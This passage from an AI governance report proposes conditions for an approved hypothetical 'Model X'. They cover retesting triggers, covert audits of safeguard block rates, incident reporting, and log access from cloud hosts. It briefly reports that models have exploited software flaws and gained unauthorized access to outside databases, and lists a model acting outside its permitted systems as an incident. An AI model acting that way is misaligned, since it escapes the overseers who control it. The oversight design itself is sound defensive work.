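An approved AI model can change faster than an approved experiment, often without anyone outside the company noticing. No US body currently has the power to approve a release, so this section assumes that a law or contract has created that power. Four kinds of change should trigger a new review.

Further training can give a model new abilities or make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer should rerun the agreed tests on each retrained version before releasing it.

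**New tools.** The same model can do more with a web browser, a place to run code or many copies of itself working together. An approval should list the tools that reviewers tested, and the developer should run the tests again before adding others.

A developer may weaken a model's safeguards by loosening a filter because customers complain about refusals. The model itself stays the same, so a rule based on version numbers would not cover the change.

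**Wider access.** Reviewers may approve a model for 50 vetted companies but not for the public. Publishing the weights should always require a new approval.

A strict rule could also delay urgent repairs. Developers should be free to tighten safeguards or fix a security flaw at once, as long as they test the new version within a few days.

The trigger has to be more precise than "enhanced growth" was. Take Model X, the hypothetical hosted model that broke into six of ten simulated company networks. Suppose the rule reopens the approval if a later version breaks into eight. An unchanged model with a 60 percent success rate would reach eight by chance about 17 percent of the time. With 50 different networks and a trigger of 40, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.2 percent, and a version with a true success rate of 90 percent would reach the trigger 99 percent of the time. The reviewers should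 also fix the tools and the time limit for each attempt, or the developer and the testers could get different scores from the same model.

### Watching use and reporting incidents

Only the developer is well placed to monitor a hosted model's use from day to day, since requests normally pass through its systems. Outside auditors could check how well the developer does this by opening ordinary accounts and sending prohibited requests without warning, much as the engineers in Gujarat made unannounced visits to repeat pollution readings.

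Suppose the reviewers approved Model X because its safeguards block 99 percent of a set of such requests. If the auditor sends 300 a month, about three should get through. Eight or more would be a reasonable trigger, because that would happen in only about 1 percent of months if the safeguards still blocked 99 percent. If the block rate had fallen to 95 percent, the test would detect the drop in about 98 percent of months.

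Auditors will also need to see some real usage records, which may contain customers' private conversations or business secrets. They could start with counts of blocked and flagged requests, then read a small sample with the names removed. Some business customers pay for a service that stores none of their requests, but the developer should at least keep the counts for those accounts.

California's SB 53 already gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and a review body would want to hear about a theft before anyone is hurt.

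Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They also count the sorting of incident reports among the choices that California has to make early. Too broad a definition would bury the serious cases. For a model like X, the developer should have to report four kinds of event:

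- serious harm to which the model probably contributed
- theft of the weights, or unauthorized access to them
- the model acting outside the systems it had permission to use, even in a test
- a method of defeating the safeguards that works repeatedly and is spreading among users

A short notice within 24 hours and a full account within 15 days would warn reviewers early while giving the developer time to investigate. The 24 hours should start when anyone at the developer, a cloud host or a partner company learns of the event. The developer should also sign a statement every month, even when it has nothing to report. NIH could not distinguish EcoHealth's missing report from an uneventful year, but reviewers would notice a missing monthly statement within days.

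### Getting records from cloud hosts and partners

A developer may rent computers from one cloud company and sell its model through several others. Those companies can hold records that the developer lacks, such as who had access to the machines that store the weights. An auditor who can request these records only through the developer is in a similar position to NIH, which had to request the Wuhan Institute of Virology's records through its grantee, EcoHealth Alliance.

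The auditor should therefore have a direct agreement with each host and partner, signed before the model goes live there. It should specify which records they keep, for how long, and how quickly they must hand them over. The auditor should also test the agreement before approval by requesting a few ordinary records, such as last week's access log, because a host that can't find these under normal conditions is unlikely to find them during an emergency.

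Copies of the most important logs should go every day to storage that neither the developer nor the host can alter. If the companies later have a dispute, or a foreign government blocks cooperation, the auditor will already have most of what it needs. An auditor who suspects a partner should secure the logs before anyone ends the contract, unless continued access is itself dangerous. NIH did the reverse with the Wuhan institute, cutting off its money before asking for its notebooks.

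### A worked set of conditions for Model X

Suppose the review body approves Model X for general release as a hosted service. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real body would adjust them after a trial period.

| Condition | Trigger | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large gain in hacking ability | A new version, or the same one with new tools, breaks into 40 or more of 50 test networks | CAISI, before release | The developer holds back the change until a full review |
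| Safeguards stay effective | 8 or more of 300 secret test requests succeed in a month | Assigned auditor | The developer restores the earlier safeguards within 24 hours or limits the model to vetted partners |
| Access stays within the approval | The model appears on an unapproved host, or any copy of the weights leaves an approved data center | Assigned auditor, from the hosts' daily logs | The developer shuts off the new route and explains it within 24 hours |
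| Prompt incident reports | A notice comes more than 24 hours after discovery, or a full report after more than 15 days | The review body's duty officer | The developer may add no new customers for 30 days |
| Monthly statement | The statement is one day late | The duty officer, using an automatic calendar | A reminder the same day; no new customers after 7 days; vetted partners only after 30 |
| Records on request | A host or partner takes more than five working days to supply any of 20 randomly chosen records | Assigned auditor, every quarter | That company loses access to Model X until it complies |
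| Fresh approval | 12 months have passed | The review body | General access ends unless the body renews the approval |

Most of these consequences are small enough for an official to impose without a long internal argument. HHS's main sanction could have shut EcoHealth down, which may be one reason the department took so long to use it. The developer should be able to appeal within a few days, with the restriction staying in place during the appeal. NIH's 2020 termination of EcoHealth's grant failed partly because it offered no way to appeal.

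Checking these conditions would also take staff time. The auditor's routine work on Model X, at 300 test requests a month and 20 records a quarter, might occupy a small team. The 50-network test could take much longer if the developer updates the model every week. The developer could run that test itself on minor updates, while CAISI repeats a random 25% of those tests and tests every major new version.
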